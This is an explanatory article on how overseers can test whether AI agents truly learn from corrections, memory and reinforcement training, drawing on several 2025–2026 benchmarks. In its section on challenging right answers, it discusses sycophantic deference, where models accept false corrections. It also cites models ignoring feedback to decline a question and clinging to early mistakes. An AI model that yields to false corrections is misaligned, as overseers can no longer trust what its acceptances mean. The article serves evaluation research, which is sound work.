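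The remedies that worked changed the text the models could copy. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of repeating one. Replacing the failed call with a short note that the attempt had failed removed most of the increase in that probability. When Gumaan let one of the models work through 24 tasks by itself, deleting the record altogether raised the share of its failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call from 31% to 80%. The model always chose the most likely token, so it repeated its mistake when given the same context.

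If the agent in the shop answers $1,999 again after the correction, the overseer can check whether the agent's earlier answer is responsible. The overseer gives a fresh copy of the agent the question and the fact about cents, but leaves out the wrong answer. If the copy gets the price right, the agent is able to use the fact, and the old answer probably caused it to repeat the mistake.

Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion weights, and within each family the larger model showed a weaker effect, so commercial systems may not behave this way. Some larger models do repeat themselves. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models details of the tests their programs had failed. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program unchanged in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. These counts don't show whether copying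 caused the repeats.

### What another attempt would have achieved anyway

Improvement after feedback can mislead an overseer as easily as repetition can. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. With two attempts per problem, it will solve 1 − 0.7² = 51% of problems, and with five attempts 83%, even if the feedback between attempts is meaningless. Klissarov, Jiang and their colleagues count a problem as solved once any attempt succeeds, so the share of solved problems they report can never fall as attempts increase.

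Models can also correct their own mistakes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let models begin a solution, changed a number or an operation in it, and had the models continue without feedback. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 reached the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 96% without the change. The much smaller Command R7B recovered in only 11% of cases. Some models wrote that the problem gave a different figure, then corrected the error. Similarly, an agent that gets a price right after a hint may have found the error itself by rechecking the database.

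Klissarov and colleagues trained a model both to respond to a teacher's hints and to predict them, then had it criticise its own answers without access to any solution. It was more accurate than the model that received hints from the informed teacher. Much of what looks like learning from a teacher may therefore not require one.

The overseer therefore needs a control in which the agent gets the same number of attempts without feedback. Yen and colleagues built their evaluation around this comparison. Their measure Seq@K is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after every failure, while pass@K is the share it solves within K attempts when each one starts afresh from the original task. They tested 16 models, many of them from 2026, on seven sets of tasks.

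One set of tasks requires specialist knowledge, and the grader checks each answer against a list of requirements. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a model's first answer had failed and counted how many its best later answer met. The results combine five models, each tested on 30 tasks.

| What the model had before each new attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the original task | 36.5% |
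| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and criticism from a model without the marking criteria | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and criticism from a model with the marking criteria | 73.8% |

The models fixed more than a third of the failed requirements after feedback from the uninformed critic, but they did just as well on independent attempts with no criticism. Without that comparison, an overseer might credit the critic with those repairs. Feedback from the informed critic roughly doubled the rate. Some of that gain may come from the models learning what the grader looks for.

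A bare verdict was more useful in programming, at least for some models. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 35.8% in five independent attempts, 61.7% when it was shown its earlier programs and told only that they had failed, and 97.5% when it was also shown details of the failed tests. The verdict doesn't indicate where the error is, so Sonnet must have located it from its own code in the additional 26% of problems. Qwen3 Coder Flash solved 32.5% both with independent attempts and with the bare verdict, and 45.8% with the test details.

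Yen and colleagues then asked whether models that gain a lot from resampling also gain a lot from feedback. Across 26 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of +0.68. But both measures include the first attempt, which involves no feedback in either case. After subtracting the first-attempt success rate from each, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08.

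This suggests that an overseer can't predict how well a model uses feedback from how much it gains by trying again, but the evidence is weak. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. In 11 of the 26 pairings, the models gained nothing from resampling, which leaves little variation for estimating a correlation. For each pairing, Yen and colleagues also used the kind of detailed feedback that had worked best on the same tasks, which inflates the gains from feedback.

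The number of attempts allowed can also change how a model is judged. On the specialist questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 0%, 17%, 27%, 47% and 50% of tasks after one to five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, with a different critic, had solved 3%, 23%, 23%, 27% and 27%. An overseer would have preferred Gemini after one retry but Opus after four, though Gemini's lead after one retry was two tasks out of the 30 each model attempted.

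### Changes that have nothing to do with the feedback

A control shows how much feedback helps on average. To find out whether a particular correction had any effect, the overseer has to compare the new answer with the changes requested. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for 842 revisions. It classified 22% as satisfying none of the requests in the feedback, 34% as satisfying some, at least in part, and 44% as satisfying all. A second model gave the same label in 80% of the cases it checked, but nobody compared the labels with human judgements on a large scale.

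In one example, the task was to advise people on earning extra money and to decline other questions. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and was told in feedback that it should have declined. In all four later attempts, it still answered the question and only recommended a different way to earn money from painting. An overseer who checked only whether the answer had changed would have wrongly concluded that the model had responded to the feedback each time.

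Conversely, a model can fix what the feedback mentions but break something that was right before. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast under 18 numbered requirements. Its first answer failed numbers 4, 8, 11 and 16, and by the fourth attempt it failed only number 4. The fifth attempt fixed number 4 but failed number 11 again. By the final score, the model failed the task five times, although it had acted on much of the feedback. The same thing happens in the shop if the agent learns to divide prices by 100 and then starts dividing prices in yen. After a correction, the overseer should therefore also repeat questions the agent previously answered correctly.

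### Challenging a right answer

When Klissarov, Jiang, Yen and their colleagues test repeated attempts, they give the agent feedback only after a wrong answer and end the exchange at the first right one. An agent that abandons any answer as soon as somebody objects would therefore score no worse. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts. The concern is reasonable because their teacher always had the solution, so a student that believed everything the teacher said would seldom have missed a reward.

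To detect deference, the overseer also has to object to correct answers, on a point the agent can check. If the agent correctly reports $45.50 for the chair and the overseer replies that the column holds whole dollars, the agent should keep its answer and cite the database's documentation. Without such a source, the agent could reasonably accept the overseer's word about the overseer's own database.

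Suppose that in many such trials the agent accepts 90% of true corrections and 70% of false ones. The figure of 90% looks like a sign that the agent learns well. But a manager who later reads in the log that the agent accepted a correction learns very little about whether the correction was right. Acceptance multiplies the odds that it was true by

0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29

If half of all corrections are true, and the agent accepts 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, acceptance raises the probability that a correction is true only from 50% to 56%. A refusal is more informative because it divides the odds by three, which lowers the probability to 25%. If the agent accepted only 10% of false corrections, acceptance would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 90%.

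The ratio between the acceptance rates for true and false corrections is hard to measure with few trials. If the agent accepts seven false corrections out of ten, its true acceptance rate for false corrections could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even if the 90% rate for true corrections were exact, the ratio could range from just under 1 to about 2.6. Some right answers also change when the overseer just asks the question again, so the test needs a control in which the overseer makes a neutral request to repeat the answer.

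Comparing how an agent responds to true and false corrections can be misleading, because true corrections go to questions it got wrong and false ones to questions it got right. The agent is probably less sure of the answers it got wrong, so it may give them up more readily without weighing the correction at all. The overseer can remove this difference by using only questions the agent got wrong, offering the right answer in a random half of the cases and a different wrong answer in the rest. If the agent still accepts the right answers more often, it must be responding to the content of the correction.

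In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, errors planted in Llama 3.3 70B's own reasoning reduced its accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 96% to 43%. This gives some idea of how much a false statement in the context can mislead a model. But a model might be more or less likely to accept a false objection from a user than an error in its own reasoning, so these figures can't replace a test with false corrections.

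### Finding the weakest hint that works

An overseer who has ruled out deference can use corrections to locate the error. For this, the overseer gives separate fresh copies of the agent hints of increasing strength:

- "That answer is wrong."
- "Check the units."
- "The price column stores cents."
- "Divide the stored number by 100."

If the first hint works more often than a plain retry, the agent could find the mistake once it was told there was one. If it needs "check the units", it had overlooked the units but could work them out without further help. If nothing weaker than the statement about cents works, the agent was probably missing that fact. If it fails even when told to divide by 100, either it can't do the calculation or it isn't using the hint. Each hint needs its own copy, so that the weaker hints aren't still in the agent's context. Each copy needs several attempts, because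 a single result could be due to chance.

It is clearest that a model has used feedback when the feedback contains information the model could not have got elsewhere. Yen and colleagues found a programming problem whose hidden tests called a function by a name that the problem never mentioned. The name appeared only in the feedback about failed tests. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt, so it must have used the feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash noted the mismatch in its fourth attempt, but attributed it to a copying error in the problem and kept the old name.

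The fact about cents is less clear-cut, because a successful hint may only have reminded the model of something it had met in training.

None of these experiments removed the hints and tested the model again. Klissarov and colleagues say they have not addressed how a model could turn what it picks up in a conversation into lasting knowledge. Even condensing the conversation can lose part of the benefit. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on a set of medical questions but hardly changed on programming problems. Only a later task can show whether the agent will still read the price column correctly once the correction is gone.

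## Testing whether a lesson carries over to later tasks

After the conversation about the lamp ends, the overseer can give the agent a new pricing task and compare its score with the reset baseline, which is the same agent's score without the correction.

### The reset baseline and gain

To measure the baseline, the overseer copies the agent, clears the copy's context and restores its notes and files to their state before the correction. Both agents then look up the price of the chair with the same model, instructions, tools and number of attempts. The gain on task t is

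gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(reset)

where r is the score on the task.

The difference between an agent's score and a reset agent's score is stronger evidence that a lesson carried over than a rising or high score alone. Scores may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier, and a high score may only mean that the model was strong to begin with. Subtracting the reset agent's score deals with both problems, because the two agents face the same task with the same model.

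Scores on different kinds of work have different scales, so their gains can't be averaged directly. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (with experience − reset) / (maximum − reset)

If an agent averages 0.55 with experience and 0.40 after a reset, and the maximum is 1.0, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, which means the agent has made a quarter of the improvement open to it. Richard Hake used the same measure in a 1998 survey of six thousand physics students.

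Normalised gain exaggerates small changes in score when the reset score is close to the maximum. An agent that averages 0.95 after a reset and 0.90 with experience has lost only 0.05, but its normalised gain is −1, which would cancel a perfect result on another kind of work.

### Six kinds of work with something to discover

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues published CL-Bench, a set of tests covering six kinds of work in which earlier tasks reveal something useful for later ones. They asked two or three specialists in each field to check that the work was realistic and that experience should help. The conditions change partway through each sequence of tasks.

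The table shows what an agent can discover in each kind of work and the normalised gain Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved with its whole history in context. The gains are calculated from the totals that Asawa and colleagues published.

| Work | What earlier tasks can reveal | What changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (40 questions) | Table names, codes and units | The database is reorganised after question 20 | 25% |
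| Software repair (19 bugs) | Where a project keeps its code and tests | A second project follows the first | 23% |
| Radio monitoring (90 scans) | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active | 24% |
| Survival forecasts (20 datasets) | Which traits predict survival | Each of five studies measures different traits | 7% |
| Poker (120 hands) | Each opponent's fixed habits | Opponents change, and two return | 3% |
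| Furniture sales forecasts (12 years) | Growth rates and the effect of price | A different store's data is visible each year | 71% |

The database work is much like the shop. Prices of electronics are in whole cents, while prices of office products and musical instruments are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that has to work out the units again for each question can therefore answer them all correctly and still score poorly. Sonnet averaged 0.16 per question after a reset and 0.38 with experience.

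The six gains average 25.4%, the highest of the 12 combinations of model and memory that Asawa and colleagues tested. Sales forecasting contributes almost half of that average, but the better forecasts may come largely from having more data. Each year the agent receives only the past year's sales from one store, but it keeps its files. If it saves the figures, it soon has several years of data, while the reset copy always has only one.

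Systems designed to manage memory mostly did worse than plain context. With Sonnet, a notepad that the model rewrote as it worked gave a gain of 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, plain context gave a gain of 20.1%, a notepad 7.8%, and ACE, which updates a "playbook" after each task, 8.6% at more than three times the cost. But Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, matched plain context with a gain of 20.2%. On the database questions, Mem0 gained about 36%, compared with 24% for plain context. The paper's abstract is therefore too general in concluding that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems.

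Plain context also benefits from CL-Bench's short sequences, which let a model keep most or all of its history in view. An agent in a working business might not have that advantage. For the shop's overseer, the best result in CL-Bench is evidence that an agent can use earlier experience while it remains visible, but it is little evidence of what the agent would still do correctly after someone cleared the context.

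Experience can also make an agent worse. At poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. An overseer who saw only the second result might have credited the notes with the profit.

A large gain doesn't guarantee good work, so the overseer needs to look at both the gain and the score. In survival forecasting, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 combinations but still had the lowest score, because its reset baseline was so poor.

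Asawa and colleagues ran each sequence five times with experience but only once after a reset, and their reported uncertainty for the gain does not include chance variation in the reset run. This omission matters when gains are small. In software repair, GPT-5.4's reset score ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 across four memory systems, although none of the systems had any memories to use. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.0. Differences between the systems' instructions may explain some of the spread in reset scores, and chance could explain the rest.

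### Taking the hints away

An overseer who helps an agent through its first few tasks will want to know how it does alone. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with mystery stories. The agent reads an incomplete story and can ask up to 20 questions to uncover the explanation. Another model, which knows the solution, gives short answers, mostly yes or no. The agent can earn 70 points for a correct explanation and 30 for needing few questions.

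The agent works through seven stories in a row. For the first, it sees a complete model dialogue about that story as a hint. The hints shrink to ten turns for the second story and two for the sixth, and the seventh has none. After each story, the agent receives the solution, the model dialogue and its own score, all of which stay in its context. In the "cold" condition, the reset baseline, the agent attempts the seventh story without the first six.

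Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 24.49 points without the six earlier stories and 37.06 after them, a gain of 12.57 points (95% interval 7.4 to 20.0). The other four models' scores changed by between −3.8 and 5.9 points, and each of their intervals included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score without hints, 44.42, but gained only 2.8 points. If the overseer had tested the models only at the end, Gemini would have looked like the best learner.

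Cheng and colleagues also calculate a withdrawal gap:

withdrawal gap = average gain with hints − gain without hints

For Qwen the gap is 50.06 − 12.57, or 37.49 points, and across the five models it ranged from 36 to 52. Failure to learn can't explain the whole gap, because a hint contains information about the current story that earlier stories can't supply. Qwen scored 86 on the first story, when it had no earlier experience, so that score came entirely from the hint and Qwen's existing ability. To separate the effect of the hint from the effect of earlier experience, the overseer would also have to give the later hints to an agent that had not seen the earlier stories.

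Even the gain without hints has several possible causes. The agent might learn from the earlier records to ask better questions, or it might learn only how complete an explanation the grader expects. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing a lesson with unrelated, shuffled or false text of the same length. If the agent does just as well with the replacement, the lesson's content didn't matter.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of comparisons. Each model has up to 84, but they come from seven stories in four languages, repeated three times. For the four models with the most complete data, Cheng and colleagues estimate that the test can reliably detect differences between learning methods only if they are at least about 10 to 15 points. Treating every comparison as independent would have misleadingly lowered that threshold to 6 to 8 points.

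### Worked code that stays in view

In another part of AhaBench, the agent, which can write and run Python programs, attempts a computational problem, receives teaching and then has to solve the same kind of problem with new inputs. Full teaching includes the answer to the first problem, an explanation and working code, while answer-only teaching includes just the answer. The overseer's first reply about the lamp was closer to full teaching, since it contained the rule as well as the price.

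Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 new problems after full teaching and 6% after answer-only teaching. It couldn't have reached 94% by copying the old answer, because the new inputs require a different one. But the working code remained in the context, so Qwen could copy it, replace the inputs and run it. The result shows that Qwen can find, adapt and run a suitable program while it is visible, but not that Qwen understood the method or could write the program again.

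Three changes to the test would help to tell these apart:

- The overseer removes the code before giving the new problem. If the agent still succeeds, it has kept the method in some other form or can work it out again. The reset baseline shows how often it would work it out anyway.
- The overseer changes the problem so that the old program runs but returns a wrong answer, as dividing by 100 does for yen. To succeed, the agent has to know why each step is there.
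- The overseer gives some agents only the explanation and others only the code. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two.

Models can learn a little from an answer alone. GPT-5.4 answered 23 of the problems in all three conditions, getting 13 right with no teaching, 17 after answer-only teaching and 22 after full teaching. The answer let it check its first attempt, and the attempt itself may have been useful practice.

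The overall scores also depend on whether a model finishes within the two-hour limit. Over all 50 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 78% after full teaching and 34% after answer-only teaching, a difference of 44 points. On the 23 problems it always answered, the difference was 22 points. Supplying code may have helped partly by saving time.

### A second submission is also a second chance

Overseers usually care more about whole assignments than about puzzles. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, has 120 sequences of professional work, each with five levels. One sequence begins with reviewing an upgrade to a computer chip's design and ends with writing a notice to customers about its bugs. Later levels draw on files, preferences and procedures from earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. A separate agent grades the work against a checklist, and a submission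 passes only if it satisfies every item.

Seventeen combinations of a model and a harness took the exam in two trials. In the first, agents had one submission per level and no feedback. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The median share of levels passed rose by 5.33 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness passed the most levels in both trials, 42.17% and then 47.67%. Claude Sonnet 5 in the same harness improved more, from 27.00% to 40.17%.

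These figures don't separate learning from the extra attempt, as *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges. The second trial adds feedback and another submission at the same time, so it has the problem that Yen and colleagues avoided by giving agents the same number of attempts without feedback. The locked levels make the problem worse. Suppose an agent learns nothing and passes any level it reaches with probability 0.5. With one submission per level, it passes on average

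0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

of the five levels, or 19%. If a second submission is an independent attempt, the probability per level becomes 0.75, and the same sum gives 2.29 levels, or 46%. Real second attempts tend to resemble the first, so the effect would be smaller, but it could easily exceed 5 points.

The two trials also can't show whether agents carried anything from one sequence of work to the next, because the harnesses kept their notes throughout and there was no reset agent for comparison. *Continual Learning Exam* describes a test that would add this comparison. The overseer restores each harness to its original state before every sequence and keeps the model, feedback and budgets the same. The paper's main results include only the two trials, not this test.

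A reset within a sequence has to keep the files that later levels need. An agent may pass level 3 because it learned a procedure at level 1, or because it can reuse a spreadsheet it made there. A run of the exam can start at any level, with the necessary files already prepared. An overseer could give a fresh agent the files an experienced agent produced and compare the two at level 3. Any advantage the experienced agent had would then come from something other than those files.

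### Meeting the same task again

The simplest way to test whether a lesson lasts is to give the agent the same task later, with its notes but without the old conversation. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) did this with 97 banking tasks. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, can search about 700 policy documents, and must make the right changes to a database. The agent completed four rounds, attempting every task once in each round.

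Tablan and colleagues compared an agent without memory with agents that wrote notes after each conversation. Some of the note-writing agents received only a verdict of success or failure, while others also received a correction after a failure, which gave the right sequence of actions. The models' weights stayed fixed. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections. For Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. These rates count every attempt separately, so extra attempts alone can't raise them.

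The timing of the improvement suggests that the notes helped. In the first round, Mistral did about equally well in all three conditions. With corrections, it solved 9 tasks in the first round, 18 in the second, 16 in the third and 23 in the fourth, while the agent without memory did not improve.

Another result in the paper is weaker than it looks. With corrections, Mistral solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory had failed four times. With verdicts alone, it solved 5. Tablan and colleagues compare these numbers with zero because they selected tasks on which the agent without memory had always failed. But an agent with a constant 10% chance of success fails four times in a row about 66% of the time, and then has a 34% chance of at least one success in four new attempts. The agent might have solved some of the 22 tasks, and perhaps all of the 5, without notes. Four more attempts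 at each task without memory would show how many.

Tests of retention also need a baseline. Tablan and colleagues measure a hold rate, the probability that an agent solves a task again in the round after it first solves it. Sonnet's hold rate was 83% with corrections, but it was 70% even without memory, because a task that an agent has solved once is probably one of the easier ones. Only the 13-point difference can count as evidence that the notes preserved a solution.

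The agents may still have been saving answers. The simulated customer's wording varied, but the underlying task stayed the same, and the notes had to record important values exactly. Tablan and colleagues reply that the notes are rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and that they also helped a different model. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. This shows that the notes contain usable information, but saved answers would also help a different model.

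The first round offers a better test of transfer. By the later tasks of that round, an agent with memory had notes from most of the earlier ones, yet it did no better than the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for one to help with another. On this evidence, the agents got better at situations they had met before, which may be all a bank needs, but showed no sign of transferring a lesson to a new one. Each condition had only one run, and the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

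### Delay, interference, revision and transfer

An AI system that applies a lesson on the next task may still fail to apply it later, for any of several reasons. The overseer can test for each reason separately by varying what happens between the correction and the final task.

| Test | What happens after the correction | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent does unrelated work in new conversations | The gain shrinks as the amount of work increases |
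| Interference | The agent does the same amount of work on databases that use other units | The gain shrinks more than after unrelated work |
| Revision | The shop converts the column to whole dollars | The agent does worse than a reset copy |
| Transfer | The agent works for another shop | There is no gain where the rule applies, or a loss where it doesn't |

A delay test has to give the agent other work during the interval, since newer notes can push an old one too far down the search results to be retrieved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting" and warns that summarising and merging notes can also overwrite earlier ones. To measure retention, the overseer compares the gain from experience before and after the interval. If experience raises the agent's score by 0.30 immediately and by 0.18 after 50 unrelated tasks, the agent has kept 60% of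 the benefit. Both gains need to be measured against the same agent with its memory reset, working on the same tasks, because the later tasks may be easier.

CL-Bench's poker games can be used to test the effects of both delay and interference. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet and never bluffs, then 30 against a much more aggressive one, and then faces the first opponent again. If it remembers the first opponent, it should do better than a reset copy of itself from the first hand after the return. If it needs several hands to recover, it may be relearning how that opponent plays.

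Asawa and colleagues try to measure whether knowledge carries over after a change by separating the gain on the first task after each change from the gain on all other tasks. With plain context, GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on those first tasks. But there are very few of them. The database work has two, questions 1 and 21, and nothing comes before question 1, so each run has only one question that can show whether knowledge carried over. A longer series of changes would give a more reliable answer.

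Revision requires the agent to give up a lesson that used to be right. When the database in CL-Bench changes, it gains a column of updated electronics prices but keeps the old one. An agent that relies on its notes can query the old column and get a plausible price with no error message. A reset copy of the agent has no such notes and may look more carefully, so the gain from experience can be negative. Asawa and colleagues report that models commonly held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

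Models can also revise too readily. In one sales forecast, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. A good revision test therefore includes facts that haven't changed. After the shop converts its price column from cents to dollars, the agent should stop dividing prices by 100 but keep dividing the values in a shipping column that is still in cents.

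To test whether a lesson carries over, the overseer can give the agent tasks that are gradually less like the original: another item, another column, another shop that stores amounts in cents, and finally a shop that stores them in whole dollars. In the last shop, the agent should do no worse than a reset copy.

### Where a stored lesson fails

When a test shows no gain, the overseer still has to find out what went wrong. The four conditions for a useful note, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls preservation, access, utilisation and effect, each have their own check:

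- Preservation: the overseer opens the memory file just before the new task and looks for the fact about cents.
- Access: the overseer checks the log to see whether the note entered the context. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, a note could do so only if the agent chose to search for it.
- Use: the overseer puts the note directly into the context of a fresh copy, then gives another copy a version that says "tenths of a cent". If the answers don't differ, the agent isn't using the note.
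- Effect: the overseer compares the score with the reset baseline. An agent may use a note faithfully and gain nothing, because the note is wrong or the agent would have succeeded without it.

CL-Bench contains a clear example of an agent failing to use information it had stored. The agent had seen several medical studies and had to forecast survival for 36 groups of patients. The current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had covered some of those variables. The agent dismissed the 28 groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same forecast, even though its notepad held relevant information from the earlier studies. Better storage would therefore not have helped.

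Small losses at each point add up. Suppose the harness saves the note in 90% of cases, retrieves a saved note in 70%, and the model uses a retrieved note in 80%. The note then plays a part in only

0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 50%

of tasks. If the agent finds the right price 95% of the time when it uses the note and 30% of the time otherwise, it will be right in about 63% of tasks, a gain of 33 points over the reset baseline. With perfect retrieval, the gain would be 47 points. With perfect storage instead, it would be only 36, so the overseer of this agent should work on retrieval first.

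The agents in these experiments had fixed weights, so clearing their context, notes and files removed whatever they had learned. If someone trains the model on the corrections, the lesson survives that reset, and the overseer has to compare the trained model with a copy saved before training.

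## Comparing a model before and after training on graded solutions

If a trained model does better than the copy saved before its training, the training changed something lasting. It is harder to tell whether the trained model can do something the earlier copy couldn't, or only does more often what the earlier copy did occasionally. Researchers have argued over this since 2025, mainly about models trained on mathematics and programming.

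### How training on graded answers works

Reinforcement learning on graded answers needs a set of problems and a checker, but nobody has to write out solutions. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model makes several independent attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
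3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. The software adjusts the weights a little, so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The next round starts from the adjusted weights. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which gives attempt i the score

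Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the problem and s is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With pass/fail rewards, the method can therefore only build on solutions that the model sometimes produces by itself. In the shop, the model would have to hit on dividing by 100 before training could reinforce it.

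Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of such training. If p₀(y) is the original probability of output y and R(y) is its reward, the new probability is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). If β is 0.2, the factor is about 148, and a model that was right 1% of the time becomes right 60% of the time. All of that improvement comes from shifting probability between outputs the model could already give. Real training only approximates this ideal, and some of the experiments below leave out the penalty.

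### Counting attempts with pass@k

To separate new ability from greater reliability, researchers compare the two copies at several values of k, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right. The usual estimate of pass@k, for any k up to n, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. With n = 64, c = 2 and k = 8, it equals (56 × 55)/(64 × 63), or about 0.76, so pass@8 is about 0.24. Putting the observed rate of 2/64 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.22. That simpler method comes out too low on average, while the formula above is right on average. Researchers calculate pass@k for each problem and then take the mean.

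Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise a great deal while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. For example, a model might start with a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. If, after training, it solves 60 of them 95% of the time and never solves the other 40, pass@1 rises from 10% to 57%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which had not had this training, with versions that other teams had trained on graded answers. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion weights. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.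 On the Minerva set, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with diagrams.

In the team's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain the fall. The team therefore made the trained model's choice of tokens more random until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, but it still did worse.

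Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and adds no new ways of reasoning. They also tried distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. This raised the whole curve above the base model's, so their method can detect when training widens the range of problems a model solves. They go further and claim that the base model could already produce all of the trained model's reasoning, based on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. But they measured this on only two problems with 16 solutions each, which is too few for a claim about all reasoning.

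One objection is that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning, and more attempts give more chances for a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues made this objection in 2025 and argued that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is also correct.

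Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, on problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the successes that base models reached only after many attempts. But a problem passed this check if a single solution was sound, so lucky guesses may still make the base models' curves rise too early, and very few AIME problems were checked. The programming results are more convincing because a program has to pass every test, which is very hard to do by luck.

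The meaning of "could already solve it" is also unclear. When a base model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, the checker picks out the right answer. The shop has no checker, since it wouldn't need to ask for a price it already knew. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success, and a model that is right once in 128 attempts is not reliable under the conditions tested. By their definition, training that makes it right nine times in ten could count as giving it the capability, even if it could occasionally produce each solution before training.

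### Problems solved only after training

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems where the base model had no successes to build on. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, into a programming language that could not have appeared in any model's training data. One family of problems requires programs that accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. By the 3/n bound, its average success rate on them was at most about 0.02%. After training on 742 other problems from the same family, it could solve all 100.

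Pass/fail rewards alone achieved nothing, because every attempt failed and scored zero. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The team succeeded by starting with partial credit and then switching to pass/fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still passed every test less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

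This is strong evidence that training can produce solutions that were out of practical reach before. The partial credit mattered because it showed which failed programs were closer to working, whereas a pass/fail checker would have given them all the same score. The new ability may still be narrow, since the test problems differed from the training problems mainly in their colours. In Sun and colleagues' other experiments, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of familiar features, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

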